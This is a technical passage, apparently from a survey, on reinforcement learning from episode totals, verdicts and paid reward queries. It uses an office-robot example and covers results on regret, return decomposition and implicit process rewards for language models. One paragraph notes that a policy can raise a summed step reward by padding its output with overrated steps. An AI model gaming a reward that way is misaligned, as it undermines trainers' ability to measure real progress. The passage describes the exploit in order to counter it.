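The robot knows where it went and what it did, even if it sees only the total. If each state-action pair always has the same average reward, the expected total of episode $k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_k] = \sum_{s,a} d_k(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

where $d_k(s,a)$ counts how often the robot took action $a$ in state $s$. Each graded episode is therefore one linear equation in the unknown rewards. Suppose an evening with three uses of action A and one of B earns 7, and an evening with one A and two Bs earns 4. The equations are $3a + b = 7$ and $a + 2b = 4$, and their only solution is $a = 2$ and $b = 1$.

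Noisy grades contradict each other. Say a third evening, with two uses of each action, earns 7, although these rewards predict 6. No pair of rewards fits all three evenings, so least squares picks the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors. That pair is $a = 2$ and $b \approx 1.22$, which predicts totals of 7.22, 4.44 and 6.44. For any number of episodes, the estimate is

$$\hat r = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top G,$$

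where each row of $D$ holds the counts for one episode and $G$ lists the totals. The positive constant $\lambda$ pulls the estimates toward zero, which matters mainly for rewards that the data don't determine.

An office with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 unknown rewards. If the inspector grades only 100 evenings, the robot has 100 equations, and at least 400 independent combinations of rewards remain undetermined. Scoring every step of those evenings would give the robot 20,000 scores. Far fewer graded evenings are enough if the reward depends on only a few features. If those features are the number of messes removed and the number of belongings thrown out, there are two unknowns, and the robot needs only two sufficiently different evenings, or a few more to average out the noise.

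The method also assumes that the grade is a sum. Suppose the inspector gives 0 to any evening on which the robot threw out a phone. Throwing out the phone then seems to lower the grade by 9 on an evening with nine messes removed and by 2 on an evening with two, and least squares gives an estimate somewhere in between.

### Actions that always occur together

Suppose the robot shreds one pile of papers for every bin it empties. Emptying a bin is worth 3 and shredding a pile is worth −1, so each pair adds 2 to the total. Rewards of 3 and −1 fit every grade, but so do 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. More evenings with the same behavior only repeat the same equation. The constant $\lambda$ breaks the tie in favor of the smallest rewards, which are roughly 1 and 1. A robot that acts on this estimate will shred piles even when there is no bin to empty, losing 1 each time instead of gaining the estimated 1.

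One evening with four bins and one pile would separate the two values. Its score of 11, combined with the earlier equation, gives 3 for a bin and −1 for a pile. If the building fixed the proportion of bins to piles, the robot would never need to know the split, since no policy could exploit a wrong one. A wrong split is dangerous when the proportion comes from the robot's own habits, because a new policy could change it.

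Efroni and colleagues therefore reward the learner for trying unfamiliar mixtures. Their first algorithm chooses the policy that maximizes

$$d_\pi^\top \hat r + \ell \sqrt{d_\pi^\top (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} d_\pi},$$

where $d_\pi$ holds the expected counts under policy $\pi$ and $\ell$ sets the size of the bonus. After 100 evenings with one bin and one pile each, and with $\lambda = 1$, the square root is 0.10 for another such evening and 1.42 for an evening with two bins and no pile. The bonus for the informative evening is 14 times as large.

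Finding the policy that maximizes this expression is computationally hard in general. A second algorithm uses *Thompson sampling*, which adds random noise to the estimated rewards and then plans as if the noisy rewards were correct. The noise is largest where the data give the least information about the rewards. For example, the noise might change the estimates from 1 and 1 to 4 and −2 before one evening. The robot would then leave the piles alone and learn more about the true split from the next grade. If the robot must also learn how the office responds to its actions, the algorithm adds a bonus for rarely tried state-action pairs.

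### How much regret the missing detail adds

$S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps per episode and $K$ the number of episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and assuming that $SA$ is at least $H$, Efroni and colleagues obtain the first three bounds below. The last is the best possible bound for the standard problem.

| Feedback | Transitions | Regret |
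|---|---|---|
| Total only, computationally hard algorithm | Known | $SAH\sqrt{K}$ |
| Total only, Thompson sampling | Known | $(SA)^{3/2} H\sqrt{K}$ |
| Total only, Thompson sampling | Unknown | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$ |
| Every step's reward | Unknown | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ |

All four bounds grow with $\sqrt{K}$, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. For the office, with 100 states, 5 actions and 200 steps, the third bound is about 70,000 times the fourth, though an algorithm can do much better than its bound guarantees. Efroni and colleagues left open how far the bounds could be improved. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues came close to the best possible regret for the unknown-transition case in 2025.

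Newer results suggest that having only one score per episode can add little regret. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode into $m$ equal segments and give the learner the total reward for each. With $m = 1$ the learner sees one score per episode, and with $m = H$ it sees the reward at every step. For known transitions, they prove a regret bound of $SA\sqrt{HK}$, which is a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ smaller than the bound in the first row of the table and doesn't depend on $m$, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below $\sqrt{SAHK}$. In a test with 3 states, 5 actions and 100 steps per episode, regret stayed almost the same for small $m$ and fell slightly for large $m$.

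This is because regret depends on how well the learner can predict the total reward for a whole evening. If each step's reward has independent noise with variance 1, the sum of 200 separate step scores has variance 200. A single grade for the evening equals that sum, so its variance is also 200. Splitting the evening into more segments gives more observations, but each one covers less time, and the two effects roughly cancel.

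Their algorithm for known transitions starts with planned exploration and assumes that some mixture of policies makes all the rewards identifiable. The bins and piles satisfy this assumption as long as the robot can break its habit.

Seeing only episode totals increases regret by a larger factor if the rewards can change from one episode to the next. Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, let an adversary choose new rewards for every episode. With known transitions, and at least when $SA$ is larger than $H^2$, the best possible regret is $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ from totals, which is $H$ times the $H\sqrt{SAK}$ possible from step rewards.

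Lancewicki and Mansour estimate the expected total reward of the whole episode, given that the learner took a certain action at a certain step. They don't try to recover step rewards, because no fixed step rewards exist in this setting. The total includes rewards from before the action, but the action can't affect those, so they add the same amount to every option. Suppose the robot's total averaged 12 on evenings when it mopped the hallway at nine o'clock and 10 on evenings when it moved on. If it earned 5 on average before nine, the averages from nine onward are 7 and 5. The difference is still 2, and the robot can compute it without knowing the 5.

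### A verdict instead of a total

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, reduce the feedback to one verdict per episode, "good" or "bad". The probability of a good verdict is

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $x$ is a weighted sum of known features of the episode. The learner doesn't know the weights and estimates them from past verdicts. Chatterji and colleagues prove that its regret, now counted in good verdicts missed, grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

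Maximizing the chance of a good verdict makes planning difficult because the best action depends on the robot's score so far. Suppose that shortly before the end the robot can either stop or take a gamble that adds 4 or subtracts 6 with equal probability. If its score is 4, stopping gives a good verdict with probability 0.98 and gambling with probability 0.56. If its score is −4, stopping gives 0.02 and gambling gives 0.25. A policy based only on the current room can't distinguish these cases. Chatterji and colleagues give a computationally efficient algorithm only under extra assumptions, including that the features add up over steps, and its regret grows somewhat faster.

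Du and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating the verdict as evidence about a hidden total, which the learner maximizes. Ordinary planning then works again. But a verdict contains little information when the total is far from zero. If a good policy earns 10 per evening and a mediocre one earns 8, the inspector rejects about 1 evening in 22,000 under the first and 1 in 3,000 under the second. The robot would need roughly 18,000 evenings with each policy to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

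Now let the inspector judge each evening in ten parts, with totals of 1 per part under the good policy and 0.8 under the mediocre one. The probabilities of a good verdict are 0.73 and 0.69, and about 100 evenings with each policy are enough. Du and colleagues prove that this effect is unavoidable. In their upper bound, regret from verdicts contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

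where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, and their lower bound contains nearly the same factor. With $H = 100$ and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, the values in their experiments, it is 3.5 for 20 segments and about 70 billion for one. No run can lose that much, since 30,000 episodes limit the total loss to 3 million, but the measured regret did rise steeply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1.

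The model assumes a fixed standard. An inspector who raised the standard as the robot improved would keep the verdicts near the steep part of the curve, where they are more informative. Splitting the evening takes more of the inspector's time, since each part needs its own verdict, and regret here doesn't count that time. Liu and colleagues analyzed whether it helps to choose where to split, for example when something notable happens. They found that this changed the regret bound only by logarithmic factors, and that segments of equal length gave the best bound.

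### Problems too large for a table

Counting visits to every state is impossible when the input is a camera image. In *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, Cassel, Luo and colleagues (2024) assume that rewards and transitions are linear functions of $d$ known features, as Hu and colleagues did for recorded data. Their algorithm draws several random perturbations of the estimated rewards, plans with each, and follows the most optimistic plan. With 40 draws, the chance that none is optimistic enough is at most about 1.2%. The regret bound is $\sqrt{d^5H^7K}$, which does not depend on the number of states. A second algorithm, based on policy optimization, has a bound of $\sqrt{d^5H^9K}$.

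These bounds describe how regret scales, but they are much too loose for planning a project. For 10 features and 200 steps, the first bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the robot has practiced for about $3 \times 10^{16}$ evenings. Under slightly different assumptions, the main term of the bound by Liu and colleagues is $d^{5/2}H^2\sqrt{K}$, which exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first 4 billion evenings. If the robot already knows how the office responds to its actions, their bound falls to $d\sqrt{HK}$, or an average regret of about 1.4 per evening over 10,000 evenings, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. Most of the difficulty in these guarantees therefore comes from learning the transitions as well.

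The linear structure matters too. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns from totals alone under much more general function approximation, but it also proves an exponential gap between outcome feedback and per-step feedback in some problems. The record of visited steps is also important. In *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026) study a learner that sees only the total, without this record. Their algorithm's regret still grows with $\sqrt{K}$, but it also grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and they show that this exponential growth is unavoidable in general.

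### Redistributing the score in practice

Practical methods replace the table of step rewards with a neural network. The simplest alternative, called IRCR in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), spreads the return evenly over the steps and needs no network to do so. In the two-evening example, each step of the first evening gets 7/4 = 1.75 and each step of the second gets 4/3 ≈ 1.33. Averaging over each action's uses gives 1.65 for action A and 1.47 for action B. The order is right, but the estimated gap is only about 0.2, while the true gap is 1.

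*RUDDER* (2018) trains a recurrent network to read an episode one step at a time and predict its return. It then divides the prediction among the steps according to how much each one contributed. If the prediction stays at 5 until the robot throws out a phone and then drops to 2, a natural division gives that step −3. The learner gets the penalty immediately and doesn't have to trace it back from the morning's grade.

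In an artificial task with adjustable delays, RUDDER learned much faster than two standard methods. Monte Carlo learning, which uses the returns that actually followed each action, took about 3 times as long when the reward was delayed by 10 steps and 13 times as long at 35 steps. Q-learning took 19 times as long at 10 steps and 100 times as long at 35. RUDDER's learning time hardly changed between the two delays. At 35 steps, the standard deviation of Monte Carlo's learning time across runs exceeded its average, so the ratio of 13 is only approximate. The task was also built to have long delays, which favors a method designed for them.

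A more direct approach trains the network so that its predicted step rewards add up to the observed return, which is least squares with a nonlinear predictor. Each training update then has to process a whole episode, which takes a lot of computation when episodes have thousands of steps. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) instead adds up the predicted rewards for a random subset of the steps and scales up the sum. If 50 steps drawn from an episode of 1,000 have predicted rewards that add up to 3, the estimated return is 60.

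The sampling also changes which solution the training loss favors. In an episode with two steps and a return of 6, predicted rewards of 6 and 0 add up correctly, but sampling one step and doubling its reward gives 12 or 0, which is always off by 6. Rewards of 3 and 3 give 6 every time. The loss therefore favors dividing the return evenly unless other episodes contradict it, and this effect weakens as the samples get larger. This places the method between full least squares and IRCR's even split.

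Totals aren't always the best signal to fit, though. On the robotics tasks in the 2017 preference experiments, fitting comparisons between clips worked much better than fitting the clips' true totals.

### Step rewards for language models

Developers of language models have the same problem with long solutions. A program can often check the final answer to a math problem, but labeling every line of the working takes a person's time. A process reward model scores the individual steps of a rollout, and an *implicit* one learns to do this from outcomes alone.

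The usual construction compares two language models. One is a fixed reference, and the other learns to give successful rollouts a higher probability than the reference does. The reward for a step $a_t$ is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid \text{everything before it})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid \text{everything before it})},$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the trained model and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so its logarithm is a sum, and a score for the whole rollout splits into step scores automatically. Suppose the trained model gives three steps probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, and the reference gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the rewards are 0.41, −0.69 and 0, so most of the blame for a wrong answer falls on the second step.

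*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained such models on 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each. It tested them with best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Adding solutions per problem helped more than adding problems. This fits the logic of the linear equations, since solutions to the same problem that share some steps and differ in others help isolate the step that mattered. Adding labels for individual steps brought no further improvement.

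This last result is limited evidence that the inferred step rewards are accurate. Best-of-N sampling selects whole answers, so a model that scores whole answers well can do well here even if it divides the credit wrongly among the steps. A phrase that appears in most correct solutions could get credit for the reasoning that accompanies it, as the shredded piles got credit for the emptied bins.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) introduced PRIME, which uses these rewards during reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME derives the step rewards during training from outcome labels alone and combines them with the outcome reward. Because new labels keep coming as the policy changes, the reward model may be able to keep up with it, which the early Pong labels did not allow. PRIME also subtracts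 from each rollout's outcome reward the average outcome reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. If two of four rollouts are correct, a correct one gets 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and an incorrect one gets 0 − 2/3 = −0.67.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only with binary outcomes. Its own method ranks pairs of attempts at the same task, so it can also use graded outcomes, and it applies to agents that take a series of actions. The paper proves that this training is equivalent to fitting a Bradley-Terry model in which an attempt's score is the sum of its step rewards. The preference predictors make the same assumption about clips.

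*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes FreePRM, which uses the correctness of the final answer to create pseudo-labels for steps. A faulty step can then get a good label if the solution reaches the right answer by luck.

Inferred step rewards also give the policy something new to exploit. If the return is the sum of the step rewards, a language model can raise it by adding steps that the reward model overrates. PURE, another method in the post-training survey, replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. For step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.95, the returns are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Adding ten padding steps at the end, each scored 0.9, would raise a plain sum by 9 but leave these returns unchanged.

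## Paying to see the reward

Christiano's formula $N + 1000F$ assigns a cost to labels so that researchers can compare algorithms. In *active reinforcement learning*, the learner's own score includes the cost of seeing rewards. At every step, the learner chooses an action and decides whether to see the reward, which costs $c$. Its final score is the sum of all rewards, seen and unseen, minus the total cost of its queries. Krueger, Evans and colleagues first presented the problem at a workshop in 2016, and *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) focuses on how much seeing one more reward is worth in the long run.

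Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, illustrate the question with a medical trial. The two treatments are cheap, but each evaluation of whether one worked costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the average results barely differ. At some point another evaluation isn't worth the money, and the trial needs a rule for deciding when to stop evaluating.

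The trial is a *multi-armed bandit*, a task in which the learner repeatedly faces the same choice and its choices don't affect later rounds. The name comes from slot machines, and each option is called an *arm*. For the office robot, the arms could be two floor cleaners. The robot uses one each evening, the floor comes out clean or streaky, and the inspector charges a price $c$ to report which.

### Query first, then stop for good

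The best plan is to query the inspector every evening for a while and then never again. If the robot skips an evening, it has no new information the next evening and one fewer evening on which to use an answer. So if a query wasn't worth its price on the skipped evening, it isn't worth it on the next.

*The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves that for every policy, there is one that makes all its queries first and does at least as well on average. Suppose a policy queries on evenings 1 to 50 and again on evenings 501 to 550. If the robot moves the second batch to evenings 51 to 100, it pays the same price for equally good answers, and it has all 100 answers for the 450 evenings that had separated the two batches. The proof requires that the success rates stay the same over time.

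### Exploration rules that misjudge when to ask

Ordinary bandit algorithms don't account for the cost of observing a reward, and most of them fail when there is one. An *optimistic* algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried arms, then acts as if the raised estimates were correct. Thompson sampling treats its randomly perturbed estimates the same way. Schulze and Evans point out that neither algorithm ever queries, because a learner that acts as if it knows the rewards has no reason to. Q-learning with random exploration fails more slowly, as it learns that each action is worth $c$ less with a query than without one and stops querying.

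A greedy rule compares the price of one more answer with the value of that answer alone. Suppose the robot has 20 reports on each cleaner, with 12 successes for A and 10 for B. One more success for B raises its average only to 11/21 = 0.52, and one more failure for A lowers its average only to 12/21 = 0.57. A stays ahead in both cases, so the rule gives the next answer no value because it can't change the robot's choice. B would need more than five successes in a row to overtake A. The greedy rule therefore stops too early, since a few dozen more answers might reveal that B is better.

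An exact solution has to consider every sequence of answers the robot might get. For arms that only succeed or fail, the number of cases grows as $T^{2K}$ for $K$ arms and $T$ rounds, which is $10^{16}$ for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

### The two-thirds power

A rough calculation gives the right number of queries, leaving out all constants. With $m$ answers, the robot's estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it may settle on an arm that is worse than the best by that much. Over $T$ rounds this loses about $T/\sqrt{m}$, and the queries cost $cm$. The total is

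$$L(m) = cm + \frac{T}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Setting the derivative $c - \frac{T}{2} m^{-3/2}$ to zero gives

$$m = \left(\frac{T}{2c}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad L \approx 1.9\, c^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}.$$

For $T$ = 10,000:

| Price $c$ | Queries | Paid for queries | Lost by choosing a worse arm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 368 | 737 | 1,105 |
| 50 | 22 | 1,100 | 2,132 | 3,232 |

A price 25 times as high raises the loss only about threefold, because the robot buys far fewer answers.

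In an ordinary bandit, the learner sees a reward for free in every round. The loss in round $t$ is then about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so the total over $T$ rounds is about $2\sqrt{T}$, or 200 for 10,000 rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, this total grows 10-fold, compared with about 22-fold when the learner has to pay for observations.

Krueger and colleagues trace the difference to arms that are nearly equal. It takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations to tell apart two arms whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$. If observations are free, the robot loses at most $\Delta$ on each one by trying the worse arm, for a total of about $1/\Delta$. If each observation costs $c$, the total is about $c/\Delta^2$. The robot does worst when this total equals the $T\Delta$ it would lose by choosing the worse arm in all $T$ rounds, so $c/\Delta^2 = T\Delta$ and $\Delta = (c/T)^{1/3}$. For $c = 2$ and $T$ = 10,000,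 this gap is about 0.06. Larger gaps take fewer queries to detect, and with smaller gaps the robot loses less if it guesses wrong.

*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph et al., 2023) proves that the rough calculation gives the correct growth rate. Its Fixed-N algorithm uses an ordinary bandit algorithm whose regret after $n$ rounds is at most $K\sqrt{n}$, where $K$ is now a constant of that algorithm. Fixed-N observes the rewards of the first $(TK/2c)^{2/3}$ rounds and none after that. Its regret, including query costs, grows as $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

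They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee slower growth. Their argument uses several coins that land heads with probability $\frac{1}{2}$, except one whose probability is higher by $\frac{1}{2}(c/T)^{1/3}$. An algorithm that makes too few queries can't reliably find the better coin, and one that makes enough has a total query cost of about $c \times (T/c)^{2/3} = c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With ten arms, a cost of 2 per query and 10,000 rounds, their proof establishes a loss of only about 33, so the theorem settles the growth rate but not the size of the loss.

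The two-thirds power describes the worst case. Schur and colleagues show that if the best arm is clearly better than the others, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of $T$. Each inferior arm with gap $\Delta$ contributes a term proportional to $(\Delta + c)/\Delta^2$, and confirming the best arm adds one proportional to $c/\Delta^2$ for the smallest gap. With two arms, $\Delta = 0.2$ and $c = 2$, these terms are 55 and 50. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million raises the regret by about half.

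### Estimating what it takes to change one's mind

The greedy rule fails because it considers one answer at a time. Krueger and colleagues' *mind-changing cost heuristic* estimates how many answers in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. The estimate is

$$\hat m = \lceil 2\,((n+1)\,\hat\Delta)^2 \rceil,$$

where $n$ is the number of answers for the second-best arm and $\hat\Delta$ is its estimated distance from the best one. (With several arms, the rule uses the smallest such estimate.) The robot queries if $c\hat m$ is less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the loss it expects if it commits to the current best arm now. Otherwise it commits for good.

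With 12 and 10 successes out of 20, $\hat\Delta$ is 0.1 and $\hat m$ is 9. Suppose 10,000 evenings remain and the robot expects to lose about 250 by committing to cleaner A. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it will pay up to 25 for answers. At a price of 2 per answer, nine answers cost 18, so the robot asks. At a price of 50, they cost 450, so it commits to A.

In simulations over 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it worked more consistently across prices of 2 and 50. Tucker and colleagues later tested it on two-armed bandits against their own adaptive rules and found that it committed to an arm earlier and was much more likely to pick the wrong one. Committing early was worth the extra mistakes when the arms were close or the horizon was short, but not otherwise. The rule also did better than Fixed-N when labels were expensive and worse when they cost 1 or less.

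One of those adaptive rules, Delta Max Regret, also works when the situation changes from round to round. It keeps an upper bound on the regret per round and requests a label if the amount the label would lower that bound, multiplied by the number of rounds left, exceeds the price. If 1,000 rounds remain and a label would lower the bound from 0.050 to 0.047, the rule requests it at any price below 3.

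Here the learner no longer stops querying for good, because a new situation can make a query worthwhile again. On recorded data from the Yahoo! front page, where the learner chooses which of 20 articles to show a visitor, this rule did as well as a regression model trained on all the data for free. The prices were only 0.01 and 0.1 per label. Fixed-N did poorly because it bought more labels than it needed.

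### Rewards that can't change the plan

In tasks with several steps, some rewards are never worth querying. The opening position in chess occurs exactly once per game whatever the player does, so knowing its reward can't improve any decision. To test this, Krueger and colleagues built an environment called long-Y, a corridor with a fork at the end, where only the two states after the fork are worth querying.

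Suppose the office robot crosses eight hallway squares and then enters either the kitchen or the lab. If it queries each of these ten places 25 times at a price of 1 per query, it spends 250, including 200 on the hallway. A robot that queries wherever it is most uncertain could make the same mistake, since it may know very little about the hallway's rewards.

The robot can recognize the hallway as unavoidable only if it knows the building's layout. It can learn the layout without requesting rewards, since it always sees where its actions lead. Krueger and colleagues note that the best plan can therefore be to learn the dynamics first and request rewards afterwards. Other methods go further and explore without any rewards before requesting labels.

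They turn these observations into a rule for how often to query each state and action:

$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}(s,a)}{c}.$$

$E$ is the number of episodes left, and $k$ sets how readily the learner queries. The value of information, VOI, is the extra return per episode that the learner expects from knowing the reward of $(s,a)$. With $E$ = 1,000, a VOI of 0.05, a price of 10 and $k = 1$, the robot queries five times. In the hallway, the VOI is 0, so $N$ is also 0. One version of the VOI compares the current learner with one that also knows this reward. Another compares a learner that knows every other reward with one that knows them all. Both assume that a query reveals the exact reward, but a real query returns one noisy sample.

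Under another rule, the learner queries the reward for every state-action pair $N$ times. It chooses $N$ by simulating the rest of training in environments sampled from its current beliefs.

Krueger and colleagues ran these algorithms for 4,096 episodes with known dynamics, deducting either 1 or 10 from the return for each query. The value-of-information rules did better on long-Y, as expected. On a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, they earned higher returns than the simulation-based rule before deductions, but queried so much that they did worse overall. With the larger deduction, never querying did remarkably well on the chain, probably because the task is hard and the learner started with optimistic beliefs. Krueger and colleagues caution that these tests are not a rigorous evaluation.

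### Searching through simulated futures

Schulze and Evans treat the learner's current beliefs as part of its state. A query is then an ordinary action that costs $c$ and changes the beliefs, so a planning algorithm can weigh it against other actions. They started from BAMCP, which simulates many possible futures from the current beliefs and picks the action with the best average result.

BAMCP almost never queried because its simulated learner didn't use the answers, so querying had no benefit in simulation. Even if one arm had given a reward ten times out of ten, the simulated learner was just as likely to pick the other arm next. BAMCP++ modifies BAMCP so that the simulated learner learns during each simulation, and it averages several simulations before ruling out an action.

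On a two-armed bandit with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, where each query subtracts 0.5 from the total reward, BAMCP++ came close to a learner that queries three times and then always picks the better arm, when there were more than about 15 rounds. With 12 rounds, querying was still worthwhile, but BAMCP++ failed to find this. Most simulated futures that begin with a query end with a low total reward, because the learner has to play almost perfectly afterwards to make up for the deduction.

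They also compared their method with two simpler rules on larger tasks. First-N queries every state-action pair on its first $N$ visits. The other rule adapts the mind-changing rule to tasks with several steps. Scores are average total returns after subtracting query costs, and the maximum on the fork tasks is 1 per episode.

| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing rule | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks with 5 states and 3 actions | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
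| Choice at the end of a corridor, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Choice at the start, long branches, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Choice at the start, long branches, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

In the last row the learner has to plan 250 steps ahead, but BAMCP++ had the same 200,000 simulations per decision as in the other tasks. First-N also had an advantage that might not carry over to other problems, because every reward in these tests was a success or a failure, so one value of $N$ suited all of them. If some rewards were much noisier than others, the learner would need to query those more often.

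The search may not be worth the computation even on small problems. Tucker and colleagues repeated the two-armed test with up to 40 rounds in the supplement to their paper. The mind-changing rule did better than BAMCP++, mainly because it already worked at horizons where BAMCP++ was still choosing at random. Tucker and colleagues' own algorithms did worse than chance with their usual settings, because their guarantees are designed for thousands of rounds and require too many queries in a task with 40.

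### Late answers and changing prices

Krueger and colleagues assume that the expert answers immediately and that the learner can ask only about its current step. The second assumption makes sense if the expert has to see something missing from the learner's record, such as the state of a drawer that the robot's camera missed. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a person on call is expensive.

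In a bandit, delayed feedback does little harm if the learner doesn't wait for it. Suppose the inspector's reports arrive 100 evenings late. The robot can still request its 184 reports on consecutive evenings, alternating between the cleaners. The delay adds at most 100 evenings with the worse cleaner, and the loss from those evenings is less than a tenth of the total loss of 1,105. If the robot waited for each report before requesting the next, it would need 18,400 evenings, more than it has.

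*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes both assumptions. After each episode, its learner asks for feedback only on the state-action pairs it is most uncertain about, so the expert can answer between episodes. Choosing by uncertainty alone could still waste queries on the hallway.

Schur and colleagues let each action have its own known price and let the rewards of similar actions be related. If inspecting the basement takes an hour and inspecting the storeroom takes ten minutes, the robot can learn most of what it needs about a floor cleaner in the storeroom. In their simulations, the regret of their main algorithm stayed nearly constant as the highest price rose, while the regret of Fixed-N and another rule by Tucker and colleagues increased. Those two rules assume a single price, so Schur and colleagues gave them the highest one, which put them at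 a disadvantage. However, they also did worse than the main algorithm when every price was 1.

Changing prices undermine the argument for stopping permanently. Suppose a query costs 50, and the robot buys 22 answers and stops. After 1,000 rounds, a cheaper inspector offers answers for 2 each. With 9,000 rounds left, the formula gives a total of about 172 answers, so the robot should buy about 150 more.

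Someone also has to convert the expert's time into units of reward, but the loss is fairly insensitive to mistakes in this conversion. If the time for one answer is worth 2 units and the robot assumes 16, it asks for 46 answers instead of 184 and loses about 1,570 instead of 1,105, so an eightfold error increases the loss by 42%. The problem is harder if no query reveals the reward.

According to *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024), Seldin and colleagues were the first to study bandits with paid observations. In their setting, the learner can pay to see the results of arms it didn't play, and regret again grows with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) extends this setting to choices whose rewards depend on known features.

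### Language models and the choice of labels

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that learn to solve math problems. The learner has no query cost, but it can request the correct answers to only 20% of the questions. For each question the model writes several solutions, and the most common answer serves as a pseudo-label. The difficulty is deciding which pseudo-labels to replace with correct answers.

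Wang and colleagues measure how much a wrong pseudo-label would distort training. Suppose four of eight solutions give 12, three give 15 and one gives 9, so the pseudo-label is 12, the most common answer. Training uses each solution's reward relative to the group, rescaled to a standard spread. The score is the length of the difference between the two sets of rescaled rewards, one computed with the pseudo-label and the other with the true answer. It is 0 if the true answer is 12, 2.8 if none of the answers is right, and 5.3 if the true answer is 15. Computing the score requires the true answer, so two small classifiers estimate the score from features such as the spread of the answers and the lengths of the solutions. The method, CARE, trains on the pseudo-labels that seem most reliable, buys answers for the doubtful questions with the highest estimated scores, and drops the rest.

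The table gives average accuracy on six sets of math problems, for three sizes of the Qwen3 model.

| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% true answers, the rest pseudo-labels | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, 20% true answers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

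Getting true answers to randomly chosen questions didn't help because the rest of the training still relied on wrong pseudo-labels. Part of CARE's advantage comes from dropping doubtful questions, which the other methods kept. A comparison run that picked questions using the exact score but trained on all the remaining pseudo-labels reached only 39.5% with the largest model. The competing methods consistently improved when Wang and colleagues trained them only on the questions with true answers.

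In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026), a reinforcement learner pays a language model for advice on what to do. It asks only if a cautious estimate of the advice's value exceeds the price. On one task in a simulated grid world, this improved the return by about 0.03 over never asking, with an uncertainty of about 0.015, and used over 97% fewer calls than always asking. On a second task it made no difference. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) formalizes a related choice for language-model agents, which pay to gather information about their surroundings before committing to an answer.

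*SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) chooses which decisions within a task an agent should get expert help with. It runs the same task eight times and finds points where runs were in the same state but acted differently. It then scores each point by how much the action reveals about how the run ended. If four runs chose one action, four chose another, and all eight ended the same way, the score is 0 bits. If each action always led to its own ending, the score is 1 bit. A choice that doesn't affect the ending gets no expert help, for the same reason that the robot shouldn't ask to see rewards in the hallway. The score doesn't require knowing which ending was correct, so it still works when all eight runs fail.

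A stronger language model stood in for a human expert and gave corrections instead of rewards. The method condensed these corrections into written rules for the agent, whose parameters stayed fixed. Accuracy on new tasks improved in all 16 combinations of four benchmarks and four models, by 11.7 percentage points on average.

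## Rewards that some situations hide

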